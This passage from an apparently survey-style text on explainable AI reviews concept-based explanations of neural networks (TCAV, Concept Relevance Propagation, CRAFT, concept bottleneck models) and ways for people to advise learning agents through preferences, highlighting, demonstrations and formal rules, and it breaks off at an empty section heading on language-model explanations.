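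Recent work relaxes some of these requirements. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) covers agents that programmers build from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so the reasons are symbolic from the start. In one example, an agent getting coffee fetches its own card instead of someone else's, and the explanation is that it believes its own card is available and prefers to use it. If the user doesn't state a foil, the alternative to compare against, the program finds all the valid ones and includes every reason relevant to at least one of them. This can make the answer longer and less selective.

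*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) addresses how a robot can find out what its user believes. People who rely on a robot for help can hardly be expected to write out everything they assume about it, and they may not realise that it doesn't recognise a certain object. The system therefore uses a language model to predict, from the user's question and the robot's data, where the user's beliefs differ from that data. It can then explain disagreements about the current situation, such as where an object is, as well as disagreements about which plan is best. However, the prediction may be wrong. The robot can check claims about its own data, but it can check claims about the user's beliefs only by asking them.

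## Adding concepts to highlighted regions

A missing precondition is a fact about the task, and would be the same whatever the agent's network had computed. Other researchers look for concepts inside the network. They keep the saliency map, which shows which regions were relevant to the network, and add the concepts the network detected there. For a misclassified husky, the map highlights the background, and they would add the word "snow" or a few pictures of snow.

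Developers of these methods often use "concept" for any pattern a network responds to, even if nobody has named it. Whether a pattern has a name matters to users, because they can still only point to an unnamed one. Four well-known methods handle naming differently.

| Method | Where the concepts or patterns come from | Is there always a name? | Does it show a location? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | A person, who collects example pictures | Yes | No |
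| Concept Relevance Propagation | The filters of the trained network | No | Yes |
| CRAFT | An algorithm that factorises the network's activations | No | Yes |
| Concept bottleneck model | People who label the training data | Yes | Only in some versions |

### TCAV: testing a concept someone has chosen

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes affect a network's recognition of zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. A program runs both sets through the network and records the activations (the values of the units) in one layer. It then trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to this boundary, $v_C$, represents the concept.

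For each zebra picture $x$, the program computes how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

$$S_C(x)=\nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of activations and $h$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the score. In a layer with two units, suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one picture is (0.5, −0.2). Their dot product is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so more "stripedness" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this product is positive. It ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises every picture's score by a tiny amount gets the highest possible value, 1.

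Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check removed a result that had made "dotted" seem important for zebras.

The analyst names the concept, but the direction may represent something else that the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, so the direction may have represented suits more than the job of running a company.

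The researchers also used TCAV to test a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. Its score for grade 1 was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight. She could suggest this because TCAV described the problem in terms she already used. But an analyst has to think of a concept and collect pictures of it before testing it, so TCAV won't reveal that a network relies on snow if the analyst never suspects it.

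### Concept Relevance Propagation: a map for each filter

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from the filters the network already has. They build on an attribution method that divides the output score among the units of the last layer and passes it back, layer by layer. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units below it in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

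$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its value, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. An ordinary map adds up all the relevance that reaches each pixel. Concept Relevance Propagation blocks every filter in a layer except one, so the map shows only the relevance that passed through that filter. The map's values add up to the filter's contribution to the score.

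The program shows each map with example pictures, cropped to the relevant part. It selects the pictures in which the filter contributed most to the output, rather than those in which it was most active. Achtibat and colleagues found four filters that all responded to buttons and keys. The filters for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while one for keyboard layouts did the reverse. Someone who looked only at activity would have thought the filters had similar roles.

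In a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary saliency map highlighted mainly the head. The new method separated a filter for red spots from one for black eyes, and identified two more for dots on the body. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that these filter names are their subjective reading of the example pictures.

A filter's name can also be right for one class and wrong for another. One filter helped the network recognise safes by a watermark printed on the photographs. It also responded to watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops and can openers, but in other classes it responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Naming the filter "watermark" would usefully warn someone checking how the network recognises safes, but would falsely explain how it recognises pumas.

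### CRAFT: finding patterns across filters

Several filters may together represent one pattern, and CRAFT looks for such combinations. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, take the pictures that a network assigned to a class, cut them into crops and record the activations for each crop. They then approximate the table of activations $A$ by the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

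$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\big\lVert A-UW^{\mathsf T}\big\rVert^2$$

$W$ describes each pattern as a combination of units, and $U$ records how much of each pattern a crop contains. For example, a crop with activations (2, 1, 4) could contain two parts of the pattern (1, 0, 2) and one part of the pattern (0, 1, 0). Patterns cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to recognise.

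The program measures a pattern's importance by weakening the patterns by random amounts and calculating how much of the variation in the output is due to that pattern. An attribution method such as Grad-CAM then locates each pattern in the picture. If people cannot make sense of a pattern, the program can repeat the factorisation in an earlier layer, using the 10% of crops in which the pattern is strongest.

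In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". Using CRAFT, Fel and colleagues found two influential patterns, which they interpreted as dirt and the sort of ski pants people wear to clear snow from a driveway. A single heatmap of the photograph would not have suggested this explanation.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether people see the patterns as coherent. Participants looked at five crops from one class and had to find the one from a different pattern. Machine learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Most people therefore found most patterns coherent, but a person who cannot pick out the odd crop is unlikely to be able to name what the other four share.

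### Concept bottleneck models: deciding from named concepts

The three methods above analyse a finished network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) changes the network instead. One part, $g$, predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a second part, $f$, makes the final prediction from that list alone:

$$\hat y=f\big(g(x)\big)$$

For a knee X-ray, $g$ might detect bone spurs, and $f$ would use this to predict how severe the arthritis is. Engineers can train the two parts separately or together, but both ways require training examples labeled with the concepts. Researchers have also begun to obtain concepts from vision-language models, which saves people some of the labeling.

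A user can correct the list. If the model misses a bird's striped chest, she can change that entry to "yes", and $f$ recomputes the species. The basic model does not show where in the image it detected a concept. *Show and Tell* (2025) describes a version that adds a heatmap for each concept, so the user can check the location too.

### Do people do better with concepts?

Müller found 25 studies that compared plain saliency maps with extended maps or other kinds of explanation. The plain maps did worse in 19 of them (76%). The alternatives varied, though, and included similar pictures from the dataset and several maps arranged in a tree. Six of the publications combined a map with information about what the network had found, and Müller reports that this combination beat plain maps in all six.

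CRAFT is one of the six. Fel and colleagues repeated the experiments of Colin and colleagues, in which people studied a classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for new pictures. Some participants saw only the patterns CRAFT had found for each class, and others also saw maps of where the patterns occurred. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over three tests.

| Setting | No explanation | Best plain map | Patterns only | Patterns and their locations |
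|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% | 84.8% | 94.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 60.0% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

For huskies, people who saw the patterns without locations did about as well as those who saw the best plain map, and those who saw both patterns and locations did clearly better. For leaves, the lead over the best plain map is about one point, which could easily be chance.

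For foxes, people who saw patterns and locations did worse than those who saw any of the six plain maps or no explanation at all. The theory behind the proposal doesn't predict this. Colin and colleagues had suggested that maps fail on foxes because they show where the classifier looks but not what it sees there. If so, adding the "what" should have helped most in this setting. Perhaps CRAFT did not find the patterns that separate the two foxes, or perhaps people could not tell those patterns apart either. Müller's statement that the combination always won holds for only two of this publication's three settings.

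Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people could tell if a classifier was relying on an artefact. They trained two classifiers, one of which used a thick black border around the picture as a clue. For each type of explanation, 25 participants recruited online looked at explanations of pictures with the border and judged whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
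|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The new method had a statistically significant advantage in overall accuracy over all four plain maps in the study. Its users still saw an effect of the border in more than a quarter of the cases where there was none. They also gave it the lowest ratings for clarity, probably because there was more to look at. People using Integrated Gradients were the most confident, although their accuracy was close to chance.

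Participants knew from the start that the border might be the problem, so they had a concept before they saw any explanation. The study therefore shows that separate maps and examples help people check a suspicion, but not that they help people form one. It also cannot distinguish the effect of the example pictures from that of the separate maps, because no group saw only one of them.

TCAV's inclusion among the six is harder to justify. Kim and colleagues trained networks on captioned pictures, such as a taxi with the word "cab", and asked 50 people whether the network relied more on the picture or the caption. With saliency maps, people were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. TCAV's scores matched what the network relied on, but the participants never saw those scores. The experiment is therefore evidence against saliency maps, but it doesn't show whether people would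 have understood TCAV better.

The reviewed studies may also be biased towards new methods. About half of the publications in Müller's review used their user study to support a technical invention, and researchers who have just invented an extension presumably hope it will outperform the plain saliency map.

A recent test of concept bottleneck models had more modest results. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 705 people either to spot fraudulent emails or to tell two species of sparrow apart. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and were right about 80% of the items each person saw.

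| Help from the model | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing concepts never improved overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount compared with seeing the answer alone. It did help people catch mistakes in one case. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

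About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, narrowly better than with the answer alone (p = 0.049). The people who used the feature may have been more motivated, though Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding the others made no difference for emails. They conclude that concepts help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see and people actively use them. A striped chest, for example, is easier to see than time pressure. Neither experiment included saliency maps, so the results don't show whether a list of concepts is better than a heatmap.

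Evidence on sequences of decisions is more limited. Bogani and colleagues describe a study by Das and colleagues in which concept-based explanations improved people's play in two game-like tasks. Participants played without help before and after a session with explanations, so the study tested whether they had learned something they could use on their own. The study had only 15 people in each condition.

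### Patterns without names

A program that discovers patterns can find ones the analyst would not have thought to test, but someone must then work out what they are. *FaCT* (2025) warns its survey participants that a pattern may be easy to see in pictures but hard to name. This may not matter to a birdwatcher learning a new species, since she can learn the pattern from the pictures, but it matters if she wants to use the pattern in a rule or ask the system about it.

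A single unit often responds to unrelated things, and much recent work uses sparse autoencoders to address this. As *ESSI* (2026) explains, a sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of features and penalises the use of many features at once. This makes each feature more likely to represent one thing. But the features still have no names, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) notes that it remains difficult to establish exactly what they mean in images.

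Naming features by hand is slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at five pictures for each of two features, tried to work out what each feature responded to, and then tried to predict its responses to other pictures. One feature responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. These are about as easy to name as features get, yet the two together took participants 25 minutes on average. At that rate, a thousand features would take one person more than 200 hours.

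A plausible name also doesn't prove that a feature matters. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a feature's strongest examples may look coherent even if the feature has no influence on the network's answer. To test for influence, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the answer changes, much as Atrey and colleagues changed the Atari games.

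Errors in the map can also spoil a good description. *LLEXICORP* (2025) asked people to rate written descriptions of patterns together with highlighted areas. In only 61% of the responses, people agreed that the highlighting showed the right place. Where people accepted both the pattern and its location, 89% found the explanation useful. Combining highlighting with a description lets users check one against the other, but an error in either can undermine the explanation.

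### Information hidden behind a name

Bottleneck models avoid the naming problem, but a named value may contain information beyond the concept it names, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model gives "striped chest" a value of 0.95 for one species and 0.85 for another. The user sees "yes" in both cases, but the second part of the model has learned to tell the species apart by the difference. The explanation "because of its striped chest" is then false, even though the chest is striped and the model identifies the species correctly.

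*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing the model's accuracy with the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the true concepts:

$$\Lambda=\max\big(\text{ACC}_f-\text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\,0\big)$$

If the true concepts allow at most 90% accuracy and the model reaches 94%, the other four points came from information outside those concepts. Correcting a concept value in such a model can make it less accurate, because the user's plain "yes" replaces a value that carried extra information. Training both parts of the model together encourages this leakage, since the first part can learn to send whatever helps the second. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that leakage occurred even when researchers had explicitly removed the correlations between concepts.

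Low leakage isn't enough to make an explanation faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true ones would. The standard model scored 0.0523 and a variant called ECBM scored 0.0017. But ECBM scores low because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, so the concepts it lists may contain no hidden information and still have little to do with the decision.

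### A list of concepts is not a rule

Even accurate concepts don't show how the program combines them. For example, the program that predicts whether a push works in the switch game could be tested with the concepts "beside the box" and "switch on". On a board where both are true, increasing either value raises the output whether the rule is "both are needed" or "each helps". If each concept's direction matches one input, both concepts get a TCAV score of 1 under either rule. The user learns that the switch matters, which is more than a bright cell would convey, but not that it must be on for a push to work.

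The second part of a bottleneck model does contain a rule, often a weighted sum with a threshold. If two concepts each add 1 when true, a threshold of 1.5 requires both, while a threshold of 0.5 requires only one. Both versions would display the same two concepts on a successful board. A user who can change the concepts could tell the versions apart by setting "switch on" to "no" and checking whether the prediction changes.

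With six concepts there are 64 combinations to try, though she would usually need only a few. Some rules don't fit a weighted sum at all. If a level had two switches and the box moved only when exactly one was on, no choice of weights and threshold would give the right answer for all four switch settings. The model would need another concept, "exactly one switch is on", and someone would have to know the rule already to supply it.

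## Advice from people to machines by highlighting and by naming

A user who corrects a concept in a bottleneck model gives the system information as well as receiving it. People often want to tell an agent what to do differently, and here too they can point or use symbols. They can point by highlighting part of the screen, choosing the better of two recordings or demonstrating the task, or they can use symbols to state a rule.

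Highlighting has the same limits when people advise machines. Suppose a coach highlights the switch cell to teach an agent the switch rule. The training program still needs further examples to determine whether the switch should be on or off, and whether it matters for pushing, moving or both.

### Choosing between two recordings

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that received no reward from the task itself. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. She chose the better one, rated them equal or declined to compare them. A neural network called the reward model learned to assign a reward to each moment, so that the clips people preferred had higher totals:

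$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If they are 3 and 1, the model predicts the person will choose A 88% of the time. Meanwhile, the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward, and its latest behaviour supplied new clips.

Each comparison took people 3 to 5 seconds, so the 700 comparisons used for each simulated robot task took less than an hour. About an hour of feedback was also enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. It is unclear how to write a reward function for a backflip, and a person can hardly demonstrate one for a robot whose body is unlike hers, but she can easily see which of two attempts is better.

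People recognise goals like this through implicit knowledge, so comparison is the better way to convey them. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, also describes asking for preferences as more natural when people find it hard to demonstrate a task or evaluate single actions. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), an agent learned double backflips from 300 comparisons. A reward model that ignored earlier moments failed because it couldn't track how many times the robot had already rotated. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) applies the approach to flying.

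Comparison is a clumsy way to convey a rule. If the coach prefers a clip in which the agent pushes with the switch on, that clip probably also differs from the other in where the player stands and how close the box is to a wall. She can't indicate which difference she cared about. If ten conditions might matter for pushing, there are 1,024 possible lists of requirements, and each choice between two clips can at best halve that number. Ten perfectly chosen pairs might therefore be enough, but a reward model that starts from pixels has no list of conditions to narrow down and will usually need far more. This is why Kambhampati and colleagues consider comparisons cumbersome for explicit tasks.

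### EXPAND: good, bad and where to look

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, let people highlight the reason for their feedback. Their example is a driving agent at a stop sign. A passenger may not know the best angle for the steering wheel, but can tell that braking was right and that the stop sign was the reason. Their method, EXPAND, works as follows:

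1. The agent plays for several rounds, and the program replays one of them to the person.
2. The person marks actions as good or bad and puts boxes around the relevant parts of the image. She can skip any moment.
3. The program makes five copies of each marked image and blurs everything outside the boxes, by a different amount in each copy.
4. The agent trains on the game's own rewards and on the person's feedback, using both the original images and the blurred copies.

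Greydanus and colleagues blurred part of the screen to test whether an agent relied on it. EXPAND uses the same kind of blur to teach an agent not to rely on the parts of the screen that a person has not highlighted.

Training reduces a penalty whenever the agent's estimates of future reward, $Q(s,a)$, conflict with the feedback:

$$L_{\text{good}}=\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a),\qquad L_{\text{bad}}=Q(s,a)-\Big(\max_{a'\ne a}Q(s,a')-0.05\Big)$$

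The second penalty applies only if the bad action currently has the highest estimate. Suppose the driving agent's estimates are 1.2 for accelerating and 1.0 for braking. If the passenger marks braking as good, the penalty is 0.2. If she marks accelerating as bad, it is 1.2 − 0.95 = 0.25. Another penalty, with a tenth of the weight, grows with the difference between the estimates for the original image and those for its blurred copies:

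$$L_I=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\big|Q(s,a)-Q(s_i,a)\big|$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th blurred copy and $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions. If blurring the trees beside the road changes the estimate for braking, the agent was relying on the trees, and training will discourage this.

In the switch game, highlighting would teach the agent to ignore irrelevant cells, but the agent would still have to learn the rule by comparing good pushes with the switch on to bad pushes with it off. Highlighting could also do harm if a coach marked the switch and the box but forgot the wall behind the box, because this would train the agent to ignore something that determines whether the push works.

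### How much effort highlighting saves

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on Pixel-Taxi, a small grid where a taxi must deliver the right passenger, and on four Atari games: Pong, Asterix, the first room of Montezuma's Revenge and a shortened version of the car-racing game Enduro. They compared it mainly with DQN-Feedback, which is EXPAND without the highlighting, and DQN-TAMER, an older method. Both use only good-or-bad feedback.

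EXPAND needed about 35% less play to reach near-optimal results in Pixel-Taxi and Pong. In Enduro, it consistently scored over 60 after 80,000 steps, while DQN-TAMER needed 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than DQN-Feedback.

From these results, Guan and colleagues conclude that EXPAND needs over 30% fewer human signals. They inferred the number of signals from the amount of play, since the program requested feedback at fixed intervals. However, all the feedback in these experiments came from software instead of people. A trained agent judged the actions, and hand-written programs highlighted the relevant objects, such as the ball and both paddles in Pong. Each EXPAND signal also contained more information than a plain "good" or "bad", so 30% fewer signals does not necessarily mean 30% less work.

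A test with three graduate students gives better evidence about effort. The students trained agents to play Enduro for up to 30 minutes per run. They gave an average of 2,405 signals with plain feedback and 2,026 with highlighting, or 16% fewer, yet the agents trained with highlighting did significantly better. The equal time limit makes this comparison fairer, but it covers only three people and one game. The signal counts may also understate the extra work of highlighting, because the program applied each piece of feedback to nearly two seconds of earlier frames. The totals exceed one signal per second, so they probably include those frames.

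Guan and colleagues also tried training an agent so that its own saliency map would match the person's highlighting, but the agent didn't learn a usable strategy in any of the five tasks. They suspect that matching the highlighting conflicted with earning reward. Blurring at random, regardless of the highlighting, didn't help either.

### Selecting an object instead of drawing a box

Drawing boxes on every image would be tedious, so EXPAND uses existing programs that detect objects and follow them from frame to frame. In Enduro, these programs highlight all the lanes and cars, and the person deselects the ones that don't matter. She can still draw a box if the detector misses something. Her choice of a car becomes a region of pixels, which the training program uses like any other saliency map.

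The map therefore comes from the symbol, whereas in most of the explanations discussed so far a person had to turn a map into a symbol. Kambhampati and colleagues present EXPAND as an example of their symbolic interface, but they also call its advice "quasi-symbolic". The second description is more accurate because the vocabulary contains objects but no conditions. The passenger can select the stop sign but can't state that the car must stop at it.

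The experiments also don't show that selecting objects is easier than drawing boxes, because the students' interface offered both and no group worked without the detector.

Even naming the relevant properties does not explain why a choice is right or wrong. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) gave two kinds of explanation to agents that had to find the odd one out in a set of objects. One kind identified an object's features. The other specified which features made the agent's choice right or wrong, which is closer to a rule.

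### Working out what a demonstration was meant to show

People can also advise a robot by demonstrating a task, but demonstrations can be ambiguous. In *Learning from Ambiguous Demonstrations with Self-Explanation Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Zha, Guan and Kambhampati (2021) give the example of a person steering a robot arm to push a ring into a blue area on the left and a block into a yellow area on the right. The robot can't tell whether the colours or the positions matter, and their method, SERLfD, uses concepts to decide.

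A robotics expert supplies the concepts, such as "block at yellow" and "block at the second position". Each has a value $p_i$ of 1 if true and −1 if false. A network gives each concept a weight $u_i$ according to how relevant it seems in the current situation. The program then adds a bonus to the task's own reward $r$ whenever the relevant concepts become true:

$$h(s)=\sum_i u_i\,p_i(s),\qquad \hat r=r+h(s')-h(s)$$

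where $s'$ is the situation after the action. If "block at yellow" has a constant weight of 0.5, pushing the block into the yellow area raises its contribution from −0.5 to 0.5, and the robot immediately receives a bonus of 1.

The network learns the weights by comparing successful and failed attempts. The two areas sometimes swap colours between rounds, and a robot that relies on position then fails. In the examples that Zha and colleagues inspected, concepts about colour generally received higher weights than concepts about position. One agent gave more weight to the ring's position than to its colour at the end of a round, but this made no difference because only one area was still free.

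They tested the method on three simulated robot tasks and a version of Pac-Man, using 5 to 16 demonstrations per task. Agents using the concepts generally learned faster and more steadily, although the benefit was small for one algorithm on the easiest task. The results are averages of only three runs, and the robot experiments assumed perfect object tracking.

Concepts reduce the number of possible interpretations, but the robot still has to find the right one by trial and error, and it depends on a reward to learn which attempts succeeded. The person could have settled the question by saying "go by colour", but the experiments did not compare the method with such an instruction. The method could also fail without anyone noticing if nobody had supplied concepts about colour. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a system without the relevant concepts may settle on a wrong interpretation based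 on the ones it has, and suggest that it should always remain somewhat uncertain.

### Giving the rule directly

A reward machine states a task as a set of stages, with rules for moving between them and for giving rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use the example of a robot that must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations on the way:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
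|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Picks up coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office without breaking a decoration | End | 1 |

Formally, if $u_t$ is the stage at time $t$ and $\sigma_t$ is the set of events at that moment, two functions determine the next stage and the reward:

$$u_{t+1}=\delta_u(u_t,\sigma_t),\qquad r_t=\delta_r(u_t,\sigma_t)$$

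The agent receives its current stage as an input, so it can learn to behave differently in the same corridor depending on whether it has the coffee. It also has access to how the stages connect, so it can learn from fewer attempts than from the rewards alone. Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, but they can't count without limit. For example, no reward machine could require a robot to visit the kitchen exactly as often as the office if the number of visits has no limit.

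Another program has to detect the events, which raises the problem of grounding again. For the switch rule, the program would need to recognise only "push with the switch off", and a single stage with a penalty for this event would be enough.

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) addresses cases in which the rule uses information the agent doesn't have. In its example, a robot serving guests at a party knows where the food, drinks and guests are. The host wants it to serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and never to serve alcohol to minors, but the robot doesn't know the guests' ages or what they have already received.

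The host's rules go into a separate program, the restraining bolt, which does have this information. Someone writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example, the rule about alcohol could be

$$\Box\,\neg(\text{serves alcohol}\wedge\text{guest is a minor})$$

where $\Box$ means "always", $\neg$ "not" and $\wedge$ "and". The bolt gives the robot extra reward for following the rules, along with a signal that shows how far it has satisfied them so far.

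This advice is precise, but the robot doesn't have to obey it. De Giacomo and colleagues promise only that it will learn to conform "as much as possible". If serving a drink brings more reward than following the rule, the robot may break the rule. It also can't predict the effect of an action it hasn't tried, so it may have to serve alcohol to some minors in training before it learns not to. And since it never sees a guest's age, it can only go by something related that it sees, such as where the guest is sitting.

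Comparing short clips would be a poor way to teach the rule about drinks, because a two-second clip is unlikely to show both a guest's first drink and his second. But a host who wants the robot to move gracefully among the guests would struggle to define the events for a reward machine, and could easily choose the more graceful of two clips.

### Asking for help with a named feature

Many tasks need both kinds of advice. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug across a table. It should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and people. Anyone can state these goals, but the width of the detour around the laptop is easier to show than to describe.

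A person who concentrates on keeping the mug upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot then can't tell whether she doesn't care about the distance or just wasn't paying attention to it. Merker and colleagues express this with a formula for the probability that a person demonstrates a certain path $\tau$:

$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

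Here $\phi_i$ measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention she paid to it. If either $\theta_i$ or $\beta_i$ is zero, the feature has no effect on the path, so the demonstrations look the same in both cases. The program therefore looks for features that vary an unusual amount between demonstrations, and the robot names them, for example by stating that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. The person then gives new demonstrations with this in mind.

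Twelve people tried three versions of the request with a real robot. In the third version, the robot always named the right feature.

| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot ... | Average change in reward | Workload score | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| showed the path it would currently take | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

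Only naming the feature improved what the robot learned, and its advantage was statistically significant. But the program also gave extra weight to the named feature when it processed these demonstrations. Without the extra weight, the change was −0.017, about the same as in the other versions. When all three versions received the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from telling the program which feature the demonstrations were about, rather than from people giving better demonstrations.

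Naming still has that advantage, because the program can apply the weighting only if it is told which feature the person was attending to. People who had watched the robot's path often misidentified the feature it had trouble with. The differences in workload were not significant, so the study doesn't show that symbols make advising less tiring. However, people guided the same arm through the same movement in every version, which may have hidden any difference in mental effort.

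Showing behaviour worked better in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), where feedback about what the robot had learned made people's teaching more efficient. The feedback directed them to the side or region from which the robot still needed demonstrations, while people without it often kept refining a path they had already taught. The results may differ because a person can see where a robot lacks practice, but when a path passes too close to a laptop, any of several features may seem to be at fault.

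## Explanations in natural language

A robot can name the feature it is uncertain about only if somebody has given it a list of named features. Kambhampati and colleagues assumed that a shared vocabulary would generally have to grow one concept at a time. Language models, neural networks trained to predict text, have since made much of the work of building that vocabulary unnecessary. They already use words such as "switch", "stuck" and "unless". They can name a concept in a picture, describe what an agent does over a whole game, and answer follow-up questions in the user's own terms.

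Something still has to link the words of an explanation to what the system saw or computed, and the strength of that link depends on how the explanation is produced. A language model may describe another system, for example by reading a record of the Sokoban agent's moves and writing that the agent always visits the switch first. It may also answer a question itself and explain the answer afterwards, or write out its reasoning first so that the answer can build on that text.

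### Describing an agent's behaviour

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, use a language model to summarise an agent's policy, which is its way of choosing actions in every situation. Their method, SySLLM, has three steps:

1. The agent plays several games, and a program translates each step into words. It might record that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left, and then that it picks up the key.
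2. A language model reads this record and a description of the task, and summarises the agent's goals and habits. If the record is too long, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries.
3. The model writes $K$ summaries in this way, and the program selects a typical one.

For the last step, another model converts each summary $T_i$ into a list of numbers $\phi(T_i)$ that represents its meaning. The program then measures how far each summary is from the average:

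$$d_i=\Big\lVert\phi(T_i)-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\phi(T_j)\Big\rVert$$

It selects the summary whose distance from the average is in the middle, because summaries close to the average tend to be general and those far from it tend to focus on details. A typical summary can still be wrong, since all $K$ summaries may contain the same mistake.

The researchers tested nine agents in small grid worlds and a game inspired by Minecraft. One agent chose its moves at random, and the summary correctly described its behaviour as unstructured. This is reassuring, because a language model could easily have invented a strategy for it.

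*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how experts checked the summaries. Six graduate students who train such agents watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the model's points, counting partial matches as half. All six students rejected the claim that one agent frequently checks for walls.

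In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% found the text better than a video of important moments for understanding an agent's overall behaviour. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three agents, those with text did not do significantly better than those with video. For one agent, those with text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted. One thought it revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". But the language model had no access to the agent's network or code, so it could only guess the agent's reasons from its behaviour. For example, it could say that the switch-game agent turns the switch on because it cannot push the box otherwise. The game does have that rule, but the agent might visit the switch only to avoid the small penalty for leaving it alone.

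The method also still needs a way to put observations into words. Admoni and colleagues wrote rules to turn the game's grid into sentences, but outside a game another model would have to describe camera images, and its mistakes would carry over into the summary.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a more restricted use of language models, to interpret users' questions about an agent. The explanations are based on lists of conditions under which the agent takes each action, and the researchers test how well these lists represent the recorded data and the task. These explanations are less flexible than a free summary, but a false condition is easier to detect.

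Another approach is to train the language model to explain. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang et al. (2026) reward it for explanations that score highly with a second model, which is designed to capture the variety of human judgements. People and language models predicted the agents' decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those produced by other training methods. This is better evidence than a satisfaction score, because an explanation that helps people predict decisions must have some connection to the agent's behaviour. It still doesn't show that the agent acted for the stated reasons.

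### Turning a saliency map into sentences

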